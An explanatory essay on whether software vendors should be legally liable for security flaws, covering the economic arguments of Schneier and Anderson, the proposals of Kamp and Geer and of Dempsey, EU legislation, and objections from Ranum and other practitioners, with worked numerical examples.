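# Bruce Schneier and other security practitioners on liability for insecure software and AI

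## Why do Schneier and others say the market will not produce secure software?

Nearly every sizable program contains vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make the software do something its owner does not want. When that happens, the people and companies running the program bear most of the loss. The vendor, the company that makes the software and sells or licenses it, usually pays little. For more than two decades, security practitioners have argued over whether the law should make vendors pay for harm caused by flaws in their products, a duty called vendor liability.

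Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist and writer, is probably the best-known advocate of the idea. In the 2000s he was chief technology officer of Counterpane, a network security company. He holds that insecure software is primarily an economic problem, and that vendors will find technical solutions once it is profitable to look for them.

### The vendor's calculation

In *Computer Security and Liability*, a 2004 column for Computerworld, Schneier writes that customers buy security products and services year after year because their spending does not improve the software that makes those purchases necessary. Only the vendor can improve it, and the vendor has its own costs to consider. Schneier's 2007 revision, *Information Security and Externalities*, lists them. More secure software means extra developers, fewer features and a later release, while insecure software means the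 expense of issuing patches, some bad press and perhaps some lost sales. A manager who compares these costs honestly will often ship the insecure software.

The comparison leaves out everything customers lose. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Weiss (2007), in the Computerworld article *Security expert*, reported on a 2007 talk in which Schneier likened the vendor to a company that dumps pollution into a river and never has to live downstream.

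Suppose a flaw would cost the vendor $5 million to fix, while leaving it in place would cost the vendor $1 million and its customers $20 million. Fixing it would prevent $21 million of damage and leave society $16 million better off. But the vendor would be spending $5 million to save itself $1 million, so it leaves the flaw alone.

Now suppose the law makes the vendor bear a share *s* of customers' losses. Leaving the flaw then costs the vendor 1 + 20*s* million, and it fixes the flaw when

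1 + 20*s* > 5, that is, when *s* > 0.2.

The vendor's decision changes once it has to pay more than a fifth of customers' losses, so partial liability can be enough. This matters because Schneier expects the attacker and the owner of the network to bear some of the fault too, and he never proposed making the vendor pay for all the losses.

The share of customers' losses that the vendor must bear before it fixes the flaw depends on the price of the fix. If the fix cost 15 million, society would still gain from it, but the vendor would act only if it had to bear more than 70% of those losses. If the fix cost 25 million, the vendor would not act even if it bore all of them, nor should it, because the flaw does less than 25 million in damage. The vendor's decision also depends on the share it expects to pay in practice. If courts awarded half of each customer's loss, but only a third of customers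 ever sued and their losses were average, the vendor would pay about 17% of all customers' losses and would again leave the flaw unfixed.

Schneier accepts that vendors would pass the cost on in higher prices. In 2004 he allowed that customers might pay no less than they already did, but argued that the money would then go towards removing the flaw. In the example, customers who covered the whole 5 million through prices would still save 15 million. But that result depends on the numbers chosen, and neither essay contains an estimate of the real ones. The first reader to comment on the 2007 essay asked whether fixing software might cost more than coping with its flaws, which cannot be determined from the externality argument alone.

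### Why buyers do not correct it

The 2004 essay says little about why the market does not produce safer products, even though customers who stand to lose 20 million should be willing to pay extra for them and vendors should notice. By 2007 Schneier had several reasons. Some markets have a dominant vendor and few alternatives, and switching is expensive because of file formats, existing equipment and the need for compatibility. In other markets, no competitor uses security as a selling point. The average buyer also cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one with good marketing.

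The last reason, that buyers cannot judge how secure software is, has the best theory behind it. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson draws on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. He imagines 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer no more than the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, buyers work out that only bad cars are for sale, and the price falls towards $1,000. Anderson had security products in mind, but a vendor of ordinary software who spends money on protection that buyers cannot see is in much the same position as the owner of a good car.

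Anderson also explains why vendors rush. A program becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, and users who have built their work around it find it hard to leave, so the first vendor to market may keep it. He therefore considers it perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A new platform must also attract outside programmers, and strict security controls make their work harder. Jane Chong, a lawyer who wrote a five-part series on software liability, observes in *Bad Code* (2013) that security defects tend to stay hidden until a product has become popular, so they don't affect whether it becomes popular.

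Peter Pearson, another reader commenting on the 2007 essay, objected to Schneier's use of the word "externality". If he buys an insecure program because he likes its features, Pearson pointed out, his own later losses are part of a bargain he made, perhaps foolishly, and not an externality. He is right, and the distinction affects which remedy makes sense. If the trouble is that buyers cannot judge quality, a trustworthy security rating might help as much as a lawsuit would. Some practitioners, including Marcus Ranum, put more weight than Schneier does on what consumers choose to buy.

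Even perfectly informed buyers would buy too little security when the losses fall on strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily spend $100 on protection against attack but would hardly spend $1 to stop the machine from being used to attack Amazon. Chong cites an expert estimate that criminals had taken over 10% of American computers, mostly without the owners noticing, for use in botnets, which are networks of infected machines controlled remotely. Schneier's own example was his mother, whose computer he cleaned of worms whenever he visited. "I'm sorry to tell you, she really doesn't care about you," he told Weiss's conference audience. Schneier's argument combines two market failures, poor information and harm to third parties, and it is stronger on the second.

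### How licences keep the losses with customers

A customer who suffers a loss might still try to recover it in court, but the first obstacle is the licence disclaimer, a term in the user agreement in which the vendor refuses responsibility for defects and losses. A column in Communications of the ACM quotes a typical one, which excludes liability even for personal injury so far as the law permits. In a 2006 newspaper interview, Schneier parodied such disclaimers with one that began "if this product deliberately kills your children, and we knew it would".

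Chong explains why these terms are generally enforceable in the United States. Buyers of mass-market software can only accept or reject the agreement, and courts have generally enforced it like any other contract. The commercial law they apply presumes that buyer and seller bargain on roughly equal terms, which is plainly false for a household installing an operating system.

Suing outside the contract is no easier. A customer can allege negligence, meaning that the vendor caused harm by not taking reasonable care. But under the economic loss rule, such claims generally cover only bodily injury and damage to property other than the software, and most security breaches cause neither. Chong describes a 2000 case in which Hou-Tex, an oil and gas company, said a software firm had failed to tell it about a bug and failed to fix it. A Texas court held that the rule barred the negligence claim,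 so it did not have to decide whether the firm had acted badly. Judges have also tended to see the hacker as the sole cause of a breach, and to treat a customer's expectation of security as unreasonable because no software is perfectly secure. Chong thinks the view that expecting security is unreasonable repeats a mistake courts once made about cars, when one ruled in a case about a dangerous design that a manufacturer had no duty to make its cars accident-proof.

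In the invented example, all this keeps *s* close to zero. Chong doubts that judges will raise *s* by themselves and wants legislation.

### The evidence from cash machines and payment cards

Schneier's remedy follows from a general rule that security works best when the party able to prevent a loss also has an interest in preventing it. His 2006 essay *Aligning Interest with Capability* begins with the shop sign that promises a free purchase to any customer who gets no receipt. A cashier who wants to pocket cash has to keep the sale off the register. The customer can see whether a receipt appears, and the sign gives them a reason to care.

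Schneier's main evidence is a comparison of American and British banks. When cardholders denied making cash-machine withdrawals, American courts generally put the burden of proof on the bank, but British courts generally believed the bank. Schneier wrote that American banks therefore improved their security, while in Britain "the banks did nothing".

Schneier's comparison goes back to research by Anderson. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson described the American rule: a court had believed a customer over the bank's experts, and Federal Reserve regulations required banks to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks told complaining customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them. In *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), Anderson found that British banks nevertheless spent more on security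 than American banks did. They used tamper-resistant hardware to handle customers' PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. He concluded that British banks had the hardware so they could point to it in court when a customer disputed a withdrawal. American banks could not escape a claim that way, so they saw little reason to buy it, and in riskier cities they put cameras on their cash machines instead.

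By 2001 Anderson was reporting that American banks had suffered much less fraud than British banks while spending less on security, and that Norway and the Netherlands had followed the British pattern. The low American spending had puzzled him until 2000, when Varian suggested an explanation that *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) recounts. Staff at British banks knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they grew careless. On this account, liability changed how banks used their money and attention, and comparing security budgets would have wrongly suggested that British banks were better protected.

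The American experience shows that a liability rule of this kind is workable. British bankers predicted an avalanche of false claims if they had to pay up, yet false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. The direction of the difference between the two countries also fits Schneier's rule, but the comparison cannot show that the liability rule caused the difference, because the countries also differed in their banks, criminals and policing. The British figures are also poor. Anderson complained that the banks kept no central record of complaints, and during litigation the official figure for the error rate rose from two transactions in three million to one in 34,000. He had gathered much of his material as an expert for customers who were suing the banks, which gave him unusual access but also put him on one side of the dispute.

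Software vendors also differ from banks in that a bank runs the system it is answerable for, while a vendor sells a program that thousands of customers then configure, connect and patch, or fail to patch. A vendor can therefore do something to prevent a loss, but less than a bank can.

Schneier's other precedent is the credit card. American cardholders are liable for at most $50 of fraudulent charges, and he says the industry developed its anti-fraud systems because card companies had to absorb the rest. Congress set the cap in a 1970 amendment to the Truth in Lending Act, although Weiss attributed it to court rulings. The cap is therefore a better precedent for Chong's view that legislators must act than for any hope that judges will. It is weaker evidence of what liability achieves than the cash-machine case, since Schneier offered no figures for fraud before and after the cap.

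### Twenty-five years of the same mistakes

Randy Marchany, the long-time head of information security at Virginia Tech and an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argues in *Cybersecurity's Original Sin Executive Summary* (2026) that nine of the ten common security mistakes SANS listed in 2001 remain largely unsolved. He blames incentives that leave victims to bear the cost of insecure software, licences that shield vendors, and a security industry that earns more from treating symptoms than from fixing their causes. He denies that technical difficulty is the explanation.

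The count is weaker support for this than it sounds. In the more detailed audit, *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Part 1/4)*, Marchany (2026) grades one item as meaningfully better, two as partly better and seven as hardly changed. The grades are his own, and he invites others to repeat the exercise. His test is largely whether attackers still exploit a type of failure, and a similar test would count road accidents as unsolved because they still happen. It is also unclear which list he is grading. In its notice of his September 2026 talk, SANS describes a list of mistakes that individuals make, but in the audit Marchany says he is examining a separate list of technical weaknesses in vendors' products. Yet the graded items include backups and physical security, which he assigns mainly to customers.

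Vendors were slow to provide some protections that were not technically difficult. Giving every device its own password required no new research, but vendors kept shipping devices with shared default passwords. Marchany, in *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Part 2/4)*, says this began to change only after the Mirai malware had infected more than 600,000 household devices and lawmakers in California and Britain had intervened. Microsoft already had detailed activity logs but sold them as a premium feature, then widened access in 2023 after a breach and public criticism from Congress. The market did deliver some security where sellers could charge for it. In an earlier version of the argument, from March 2026, Marchany credits the improvement in backups to cloud companies that found they could sell them by subscription.

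Other items look hard, or look like the customer's job. When SANS and the FBI published a list of the top 20 vulnerabilities in 2001, eWeek's *FBIs Top 20 Security Vulnerabilities Look Familiar* reported that many experts thought the old holes stayed open because system administrators were overworked. Marchany's favourite illustration, the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, fits that explanation better than his own. The attackers used a flaw in Apache Struts, a free open-source component, two months after its supplier released a patch. Equifax had not installed the patch, and it paid a $575 million settlement.

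Marchany also grants that Microsoft's security programme after 2002 made its software materially better, even though Microsoft didn't face the liability he and Schneier want. Market failure is a good explanation for flaws that had a known, cheap fix, such as default passwords. But phishing and late patching would be just as likely to persist if they were simply hard problems.

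## What liability rules have they proposed?

A workable liability rule has to distinguish a shared default password from a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found. The practitioners who want vendors to pay make this distinction in different places, and some hardly make it at all. They also mean different things by "liability". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sorts the possible rules into two broad groups, one based on lawsuits and the other on regulation. Lawsuits can rest on negligence or on strict liability, which makes a vendor pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was.

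### Schneier's shared fault

Schneier's 2024 blog post *On Software Liabilities* reprints a 2003 passage that lists four parties to a typical attack: the company that sold the vulnerable software, the author of the attack tool, the attacker who used it, and the owner who was supposed to defend the network. He complains that "today one hundred percent of the cost falls on the network owner". He argues that courts already divide blame after car accidents, and that restaurants are still held responsible for food safety even though no kitchen can remove every hazard.

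In *Information Security and Liabilities*, Schneier (2008) recounts recommending to a House of Lords inquiry that vendors be liable "when they are at fault", which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. He has said little about how a court should recognise fault. In *Liabilities and Software Vulnerabilities* (2005), he wrote only that a reasonable amount of liability lies somewhere between 0% and 100%, and that he wanted the courts to decide where.

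Schneier argued that vendors should be liable rather than individual programmers. According to press reports, Howard Schmidt, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, had proposed making programmers liable. Schmidt replied that the reports were wrong and that he wanted liability for neither programmers nor vendors. Schneier objected to the reported proposal because suing programmers would not change vendors' costs and so would not change their decisions. Several programmers who commented on his post added that managers set their deadlines and refuse them time for security work.

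The comparison with car accidents does not settle who pays the share of an attacker who is never caught. If a court assigns 50% of a $100,000 loss to the vendor, 20% to the customer and 30% to a thief who is never found, and each party owes only its own share, the customer recovers $50,000. Under joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the defendants' combined share from any one of them, the vendor pays $80,000. American states differ on which rule applies, and Schneier does not choose between them. The choice matters more for software than for cars because hackers, unlike most drivers in accidents, can almost never be found.

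Schneier calls the insurance industry "key to making this work". An insurer that pays a vendor's claims has a reason to charge careless vendors more, so carelessness would cost a vendor money every year, not only when somebody sued. But the insurer has to be able to tell which vendors are careless. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, doubted in 2008 that insurers could, since nobody had a trustworthy measure of how secure a program was. If premiums don't reflect security, careful and careless vendors pay the same and pass the cost on to their customers, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

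In *Software Liabilities and Free Software*, Schneier would exempt people who give software away, reasoning that this kind of liability is part of a contract and that free software involves no contract. Companies such as Red Hat, which sell support for free software, would sell liability cover with it. This reasoning protects volunteers, but it fits badly with the rest of his case. His best argument for liability is harm to strangers, and a stranger whose website goes down under attack from hijacked home computers has no contract with the software's vendor either. Making the vendor liable for that harm requires a duty that does not depend on a sale, and volunteers would then need an explicit exemption. He suggests one modelled on the Good Samaritan laws that protect people who stop to help the injured.

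### Devices that can injure people

By 2018 Schneier was asking for regulation as well as lawsuits. His book that year, *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, deals with cars, medical devices and household appliances that are now computers connected to the internet. In *For Safety’s Sake, We Must Slow Innovation in Internet-Connected Things*, an MIT Technology Review interview about the book, he called for flexible standards, rigid rules and "tough liability laws", with penalties large enough to hurt a company's earnings. Standards and rules set out what a vendor should do before it sells a product. Liability makes it expensive to ignore them and can also apply to mistakes that no rule covers.

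When the interviewer asked whether "strict liability laws" would chill innovation, Schneier agreed that they would and said connected devices needed that, as with new drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants. He was defending severe laws and had not converted to strict liability in the legal sense. In 2024 he was still reprinting the passage on shared fault.

Physical danger strengthens Schneier's case for liability, partly because it undermines the industry's usual remedy of patching flaws after sale. One chapter of his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* is titled "Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm". A vendor can sell a flawed phone and repair it later with fairly little harm to the owner, but a carmaker can't reasonably expect drivers to wait a week for a patch when a hacker could crash their cars.

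Injury claims also avoid the economic loss rule, which defeated Hou-Tex, so a driver hurt in a hacked car starts from a much better position than a company that has lost money. Schneier conceded in the interview that most attacks still involved data rather than injuries, so in 2018 this part of his argument was largely a forecast.

### Kamp and Geer's choice: source code or liability

Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer, proposed in 2011 that vendors should choose their own regime. Schneier (2011), in *An Interesting Software Liability Proposal*, quoted his two main clauses. Dan Geer, then chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that backs technology for the CIA, put the scheme forward as his and Kamp's joint proposal in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014), the keynote at that year's Black Hat security conference. Geer's text, which Kill Screen reproduces,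 has three clauses:

- **Clause 0** sends deliberate damage to the criminal law.
- **Clause 1** limits the vendor's liability to a refund if it delivers "complete and buildable source code" with a licence that lets the customer disable any function or code.
- **Clause 2** makes the vendor liable in every other case for "whatever damage your software causes when it is used normally".

A transition period of at most five years would give vendors time to improve their products or publish their code.

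Clause 1 lets customers switch off parts of the program but gives them no right to change how it works, and the vendor keeps its other copyrights. The vendor must also list the components it took from elsewhere. The refund limit applies whether or not the customer reads any of this. Geer's example of normal use is plugging in a USB stick from a salesman and copying the product documentation. If that turns the computer into part of a botnet, the operating system is defective and its vendor pays.

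The scheme avoids having to define carelessness, but that makes it stricter on vendors. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, pointed out under Schneier's post that Clause 2 goes well beyond the "normal product liability" Kamp said it would impose. American law generally makes a manufacturer pay for a dangerous design only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Clause 2 has no such test, so a vendor would have to pay even for a flaw that nobody knew how to avoid.

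Clause 1 errs the other way. Receiving a million lines of code doesn't help a household judge the software, and disabling a flawed function doesn't help if the household needs it. Geer answers that published code and a list of components give customers some basis for trust, presumably because experts can inspect the code on everyone's behalf. Experts sometimes do, but a vendor could also publish terrible code that nobody reads and owe its customers only a refund.

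### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

Jim Dempsey, a technology policy specialist at Stanford and Berkeley, classifies software flaws, whereas Kamp and Geer classify vendors. His *Standards for Software Liability*, a 2024 paper for the legal site Lawfare, finds that warranty, negligence, product liability and certification all raise the same question: "How buggy is too buggy?" Courts answer it with a standard of care, the level of precaution below which a vendor becomes liable. Dempsey wants Congress to set much of that standard in advance. In a podcast interview, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), he argues that courts took decades to work out the standard for cars case by case. Juries also give no reasons. A verdict form records that a product was unreasonably dangerous and what the defendant owes, so the next vendor can learn very little from it.

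Dempsey's minimum standard is a list of features that a product must not have. The list would be drawn from weaknesses, which are types of mistake, rather than the vulnerabilities they cause in particular products. Dempsey puts new vulnerabilities at about 25,000 a year, but MITRE, a research organisation that works mostly for the US government, listed only 934 weaknesses. He thinks close to half of the weaknesses in MITRE's annual ranking of the worst had appeared every year since the ranking began in 2019. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would consult the public and pick the weaknesses definite enough to put into law, perhaps two dozen or perhaps a hundred. The list would include default passwords and path traversal, in which an attacker enters a file path that leads outside the folder a program is meant to serve. If a listed weakness led to harm, the vendor would be liable almost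 automatically.

For everything above the floor, Dempsey borrows the test Grimmelmann described. A court would ask whether the vendor had rejected a safer design that would have cost little more, and whether that made its product unreasonably dangerous.

A safe harbour then protects vendors from liability for hard-to-detect flaws if they followed stated practices. These might include tracking where outside components came from, running tools that search code for bugs, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input to see whether it breaks. Dempsey does not think existing guidance is precise enough. The Secure Software Development Framework published by NIST, the US standards institute, lets developers define their own risks, so a developer that understates its risks can comply while doing little.

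The scheme would work through private lawsuits, mainly between businesses. A customer could sue only after an attacker had exploited a flaw and caused damage. Some members of Dempsey's working group wanted liability for every flaw, but he feared that people would hunt for harmless bugs to sue over, like patent trolls. Customers would keep some responsibility, and Assured (2024) reports that Dempsey expects courts to divide it between vendor and user based on the facts of each case, which is close to Schneier's position.

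Schneier welcomed the scheme and described it as sorting flaws into three buckets: easy flaws the vendor should have fixed, flaws too hard to expect the vendor to find, and "the stuff in the middle", which courts can handle. The buckets are less separate in practice because the safe harbour depends on how the vendor worked and how hard the flaw was to detect, and a court may have to decide both.

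### Two flaws under the three schemes

A hypothetical vendor sells networked video recorders. An attacker breaks into one at a small firm, uses it to reach the firm's accounts and steals $100,000. In one version, the vendor shipped every recorder with the same password. In the other, the attacker got in through a rare timing interaction between two components that are safe separately, which the vendor had missed despite following all the approved practices.

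| Scheme | Shared factory password | Rare timing flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier | The vendor probably bears a large share. The firm may bear some for exposing the recorder to the internet. | The vendor probably owes nothing, unless it ignored a warning. |
| Kamp and Geer, with source code | The vendor refunds the price. | The vendor refunds the price. |
| Kamp and Geer, without source code | The vendor owes the full $100,000. | The vendor owes the full $100,000. |
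| Dempsey | The vendor is liable, less any share for the firm's own fault. | The safe harbour protects the vendor. |

Schneier's and Dempsey's rules lead to similar results, but under Dempsey's, a vendor can tell before shipping whether it would be liable. Under Kamp and Geer's rule, a vendor's liability is the same whether the harm came from a blunder or bad luck.

If the obscure flaw were instead a path traversal that appeared only under an equally rare combination of settings, Dempsey's floor would make the vendor liable, although the flaw would be just as hard to find. Resilient Cyber's *Software* quotes this objection from Jeff Williams, who helped create a widely used list of web application risks. Williams wrote that every type of vulnerability has instances that run from "completely obvious to insanely complex". A default password is always easy to recognise, so it belongs in the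 floor. Path traversal is a weaker candidate unless the rule also requires that ordinary testing would have caught the particular instance. That requirement would bring back some of the uncertainty Dempsey wants to remove.

### Inspectors instead of lawsuits

In *Regulation, Liability, and Computer Security*, Schneier (2005) took seriously an argument that lawsuits were the wrong tool. He linked to an essay by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson that compared software with the high-pressure steam engines of the 1800s, and called it "definitely worth thinking about some more". Boilers killed thousands of people. Engineers assumed that operators would be careful and competent, but operators had little training and owners made more money by overriding the safety devices. Public pressure eventually brought government regulation, and engineers' associations and insurers later added their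 own standards.

A federal law of 1838 treated a steamboat boiler explosion as prima facie evidence of the owner's negligence, and also provided for weak inspections. Explosions continued, and in 1852 Congress introduced pressure tests, licensed engineers and a stronger inspection service. The episode is good evidence for competent inspectors but weaker evidence against liability, because the 1838 law's inspections were also inadequate.

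Inspectors have an advantage over lawsuits where losses are small and scattered. Nobody will sue over an afternoon spent cleaning worms off a parent's computer, but a regulator can forbid the default password that let them in, and can act before anyone gets hurt. But an inspector can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. As one of Schneier's readers more or less pointed out, attackers look for ways around a safeguard, which steam pressure does not do with a safety valve. Leveson also warned in her essay that badly written standards could move responsibility from manufacturers to agencies with much less control over the product.

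In *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024), Steven Lipner, who helped build Microsoft's secure development programme, rejects tort liability and proposes that vendors disclose how they develop their software. His proposal builds on a 2021 executive order about software for the federal government, which required covered sellers to attest that they followed secure practices. As Pell and Dempsey discuss, a false attestation can bring penalties under the False Claims Act. A vendor can therefore be penalised for misstating its practices even if it isn't liable for the flaw itself, but private customers have no equivalent protection.

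Schneier and Dempsey both combined regulation with liability. Dempsey's minimum standard for software is in effect a regulation that customers would enforce in court. He chose lawsuits because he doubted that any agency had the expertise and resources to enforce it.

### What lawmakers took up

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee accepted Schneier's recommendation in its 2007 report *Personal Internet Security*. It wanted vendors to be liable for demonstrable negligence regardless of their licence terms. The committee had also heard from Alan Cox, a leading Linux developer. OSNews reported that Cox thought developers had a moral duty to write secure code but should not be liable for it. The government rejected the report's recommendations that autumn. In July 2008 the committee repeated its call for liability, without success.

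In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration promised legislation to make vendors liable, with a safe harbour. The safe harbour, quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, would protect companies that "securely develop and maintain their software products and services" and would draw on the NIST framework that Dempsey considers too loose. Dempsey thought the safe harbour was partly a political necessity, because the industry would have defeated any proposal it could describe as unlimited liability.

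Dempsey told Dark Reading, for *Software Security* (2024), that officials saw liability as "a 10-year issue". The Record later found that the idea had not produced results, because its supporters had several competing designs and the industry warned that liability would wreck innovation. The administration left office in January 2025 without a liability law, and in 2026 Marchany still complained that licences shielded vendors.

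The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so a claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Vendors cannot exclude this liability in their licences. They generally have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This is harder to establish than Dempsey's safe harbour because it depends on what anyone could have discovered. Schneier would give the hacker a share of the fault, but under the directive a third party's act does not reduce what the vendor owes the victim.

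Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes professional data and property that people use exclusively for professional purposes. The firm with the video recorder would recover none of its $100,000. A householder whose bank account a thief had emptied would also recover nothing, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

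The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security standards that regulators enforce. It requires makers of connected hardware and software to ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, make the default settings secure and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting starts on 11 September 2026, and the main duties start on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

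The act doesn't compensate victims, but a vendor's breach of it can help them claim compensation under the directive. Courts must presume a product defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. From late 2027, someone injured by a hacked appliance may therefore be able to cite the vendor's breach of the act, and the vendor would then have to prove that the product was not defective.

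## Why do other practitioners expect liability to misfire, and what does the evidence show?

Many practitioners agree with Schneier that vendors have too little reason to write secure software, but oppose making vendors liable. They object to the effects they expect lawsuits to have, and there is evidence from other industries on some of those effects.

### Innovation and the price of lawyers

Marcus Ranum, then chief security officer of Tenable Network Security, debated Schneier at the 2012 RSA security conference. He agreed that most software was bad and that buyers had few alternatives, but he blamed the buyers. According to TechCentral.ie's *Security experts debate how to ensure secure software*, Ranum said consumers had chosen mediocre products and driven the companies that made reliable ones out of business. "Dancing pigs is all we want," he said, meaning that people buy new features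 they don't need.

Ranum expected large vendors to hire good lawyers and get away with paying less. He also equated liability with regulation and, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA 2012* (2012), thought it would stifle a growing industry. He wanted customers to keep their existing software and refuse upgrades until the new version was solid. Schneier won about three-quarters of the audience vote, but that measures only opinion at one conference. Ranum's boycott also has an incentive problem that Schneier's economic arguments would predict, because each customer who joins gives up the new features while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Old versions also eventually stop receiving patches, so a long boycott could leave customers less secure.

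Howard Schmidt thought programmers should be accountable to their employers, who should give them training and better tools. In *Howard Schmidt on Software Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2005) quotes him as opposing liability "as long as we continue to see market forces improve software". Schmidt expected companies facing large judgments to cut salaries, raise prices or lay people off. Schneier replied that Schmidt's approach did not correct the market failure.

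Research on medical devices partly supports Ranum and Schmidt. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. Their data included 37 large groups of lawsuits, made up of 215,483 individual cases by their count, against 16 firms. These groups lasted about seven years on average, during which a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a new product in the affected category. Its competitors in that category slowed less. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, patenting did not fall, and devices introduced afterwards were safer. But seven years is a long time in software, so even a temporary slowdown could mean that a vendor releases several fewer versions of its product.

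The study also mentions that lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during litigation, because claimants may use the change as evidence that the original was defective. A software patch is a redesign, and a vendor that delays one for legal reasons leaves its customers exposed. A liability law would need to stop courts from treating a patch as an admission that the original software was defective.

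A different set of lawsuits did much more damage. After Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied it with polymer. Other suppliers feared similar claims and began to leave the implant market. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures had led to the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so weaker demand for implants is an unlikely explanation. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from safer products.

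Liability can also encourage innovation, since a firm that expects claims has a reason to develop safer designs. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study in which large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. They had earlier found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Ranum's general claim that liability stifles innovation is therefore too strong, but the harm to innovation can be severe when plaintiffs sue suppliers who earn little from the risky product.

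His point about lawyers is harder to answer. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report that it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, on average, to get a dollar to the victim of a product accident. Techdirt adds that a safe harbour is little help to a vendor that must go to court to prove it applies. If defending a case cost $1 million, a vendor with $5 million in annual revenue would spend a fifth of that revenue even if it won, while a large vendor could easily absorb the expense. The objection counts more heavily against Schneier's plan to let courts decide than against Dempsey's fixed list of forbidden features, which would leave less to argue about.

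### Proving the loss and the cause

Ranum asked during the debate, "How do we value how much it cost to get hacked?" A company can count money that a thief has taken, but it will struggle to price a stolen design or customers' lost trust. It must also show what caused the loss. In *RE*, a security mailing list reply to a news report about Schneier, Andrew Kalat (2007) predicted that vendors would accuse customers of mismanaging the firewall, failing to patch or choosing weak passwords. He thought a vendor could accept liability only if it also took over operating its product.

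Losses that customers cannot prove weaken the vendor's incentive in the same way as losses they never sue over. In the earlier example, the fix cost $5 million, and the flaw cost the vendor $1 million and its customers $20 million. Suppose the vendor owes 40% of customers' losses, but customers can prove only 30% of those losses. The vendor then expects to pay

1 + (0.4 × 0.3 × 20) = 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 million.

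That is less than the fix would cost, so the vendor leaves the flaw in place. If customers could prove all their losses, the vendor would owe 9 million and would fix the flaw. At a 40% share, it fixes the flaw only if customers can prove more than half of their losses.

Vendors could also write contracts that make claims harder. One reader of Schneier's 2024 post imagined a network equipment company that would refuse liability if a customer also used another company's products. Another reader recalled a similar arrangement for payment-card software, in which a merchant who ignored the vendor's installation guide became liable for fraud again.

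Courts can divide the blame, as Schneier wants, only if someone can establish what happened. Moving the burden of proof to the vendor would help more. The American rule on disputed cash-machine withdrawals put the burden on the banks, which was workable partly because they ran the machines and kept the records. A vendor whose program runs on customers' own computers may know nothing about their settings. But a vendor that runs the program for them as an online service has the records and installs the patches itself. Kalat's condition is then largely met, and his objection is much weaker.

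In February 2026, a practitioner writing in Energy Central's *Should software developers be held liable for vulnerabilities?* argued that developers are already legally liable if users can prove that bad security practices led to a breach. That view is too optimistic, at least in the United States, because of licence disclaimers and the economic loss rule. A user would also still have to find the proof.

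### Known types of flaw, hidden instances

Jeff Williams objected that a familiar type of flaw can be very hard to find in a particular program. Robert Graham, a security researcher, made the same objection in 2024, using path traversal as the example. In a comment on Schneier's post, Robert Thau linked to Graham's reply and added the example of code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to treat input as commands. Code injection often requires very specific conditions, so a vendor can test for it and still miss a case.

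However, a vendor can sometimes limit the harm from a type of flaw without finding every instance of it. For example, it can confine a web server to a single folder, so that a path traversal flaw it missed exposes nothing outside that folder. Liability would give vendors a reason to adopt such protections.

Automatic liability would also still reward a vendor for finding most of its flaws. Suppose a program has 100 instances of a listed weakness, and each has an independent 10% chance of being the way in for an attacker during the year. A vendor that does nothing will almost certainly face a successful attack. If it removes 95 of them, the chance falls to

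1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The work more than halves the risk, but about four in ten such vendors would still have to pay. That is acceptable if the law is mainly meant to compensate customers, but much less acceptable if it is meant to single out careless vendors.

### Open-source developers

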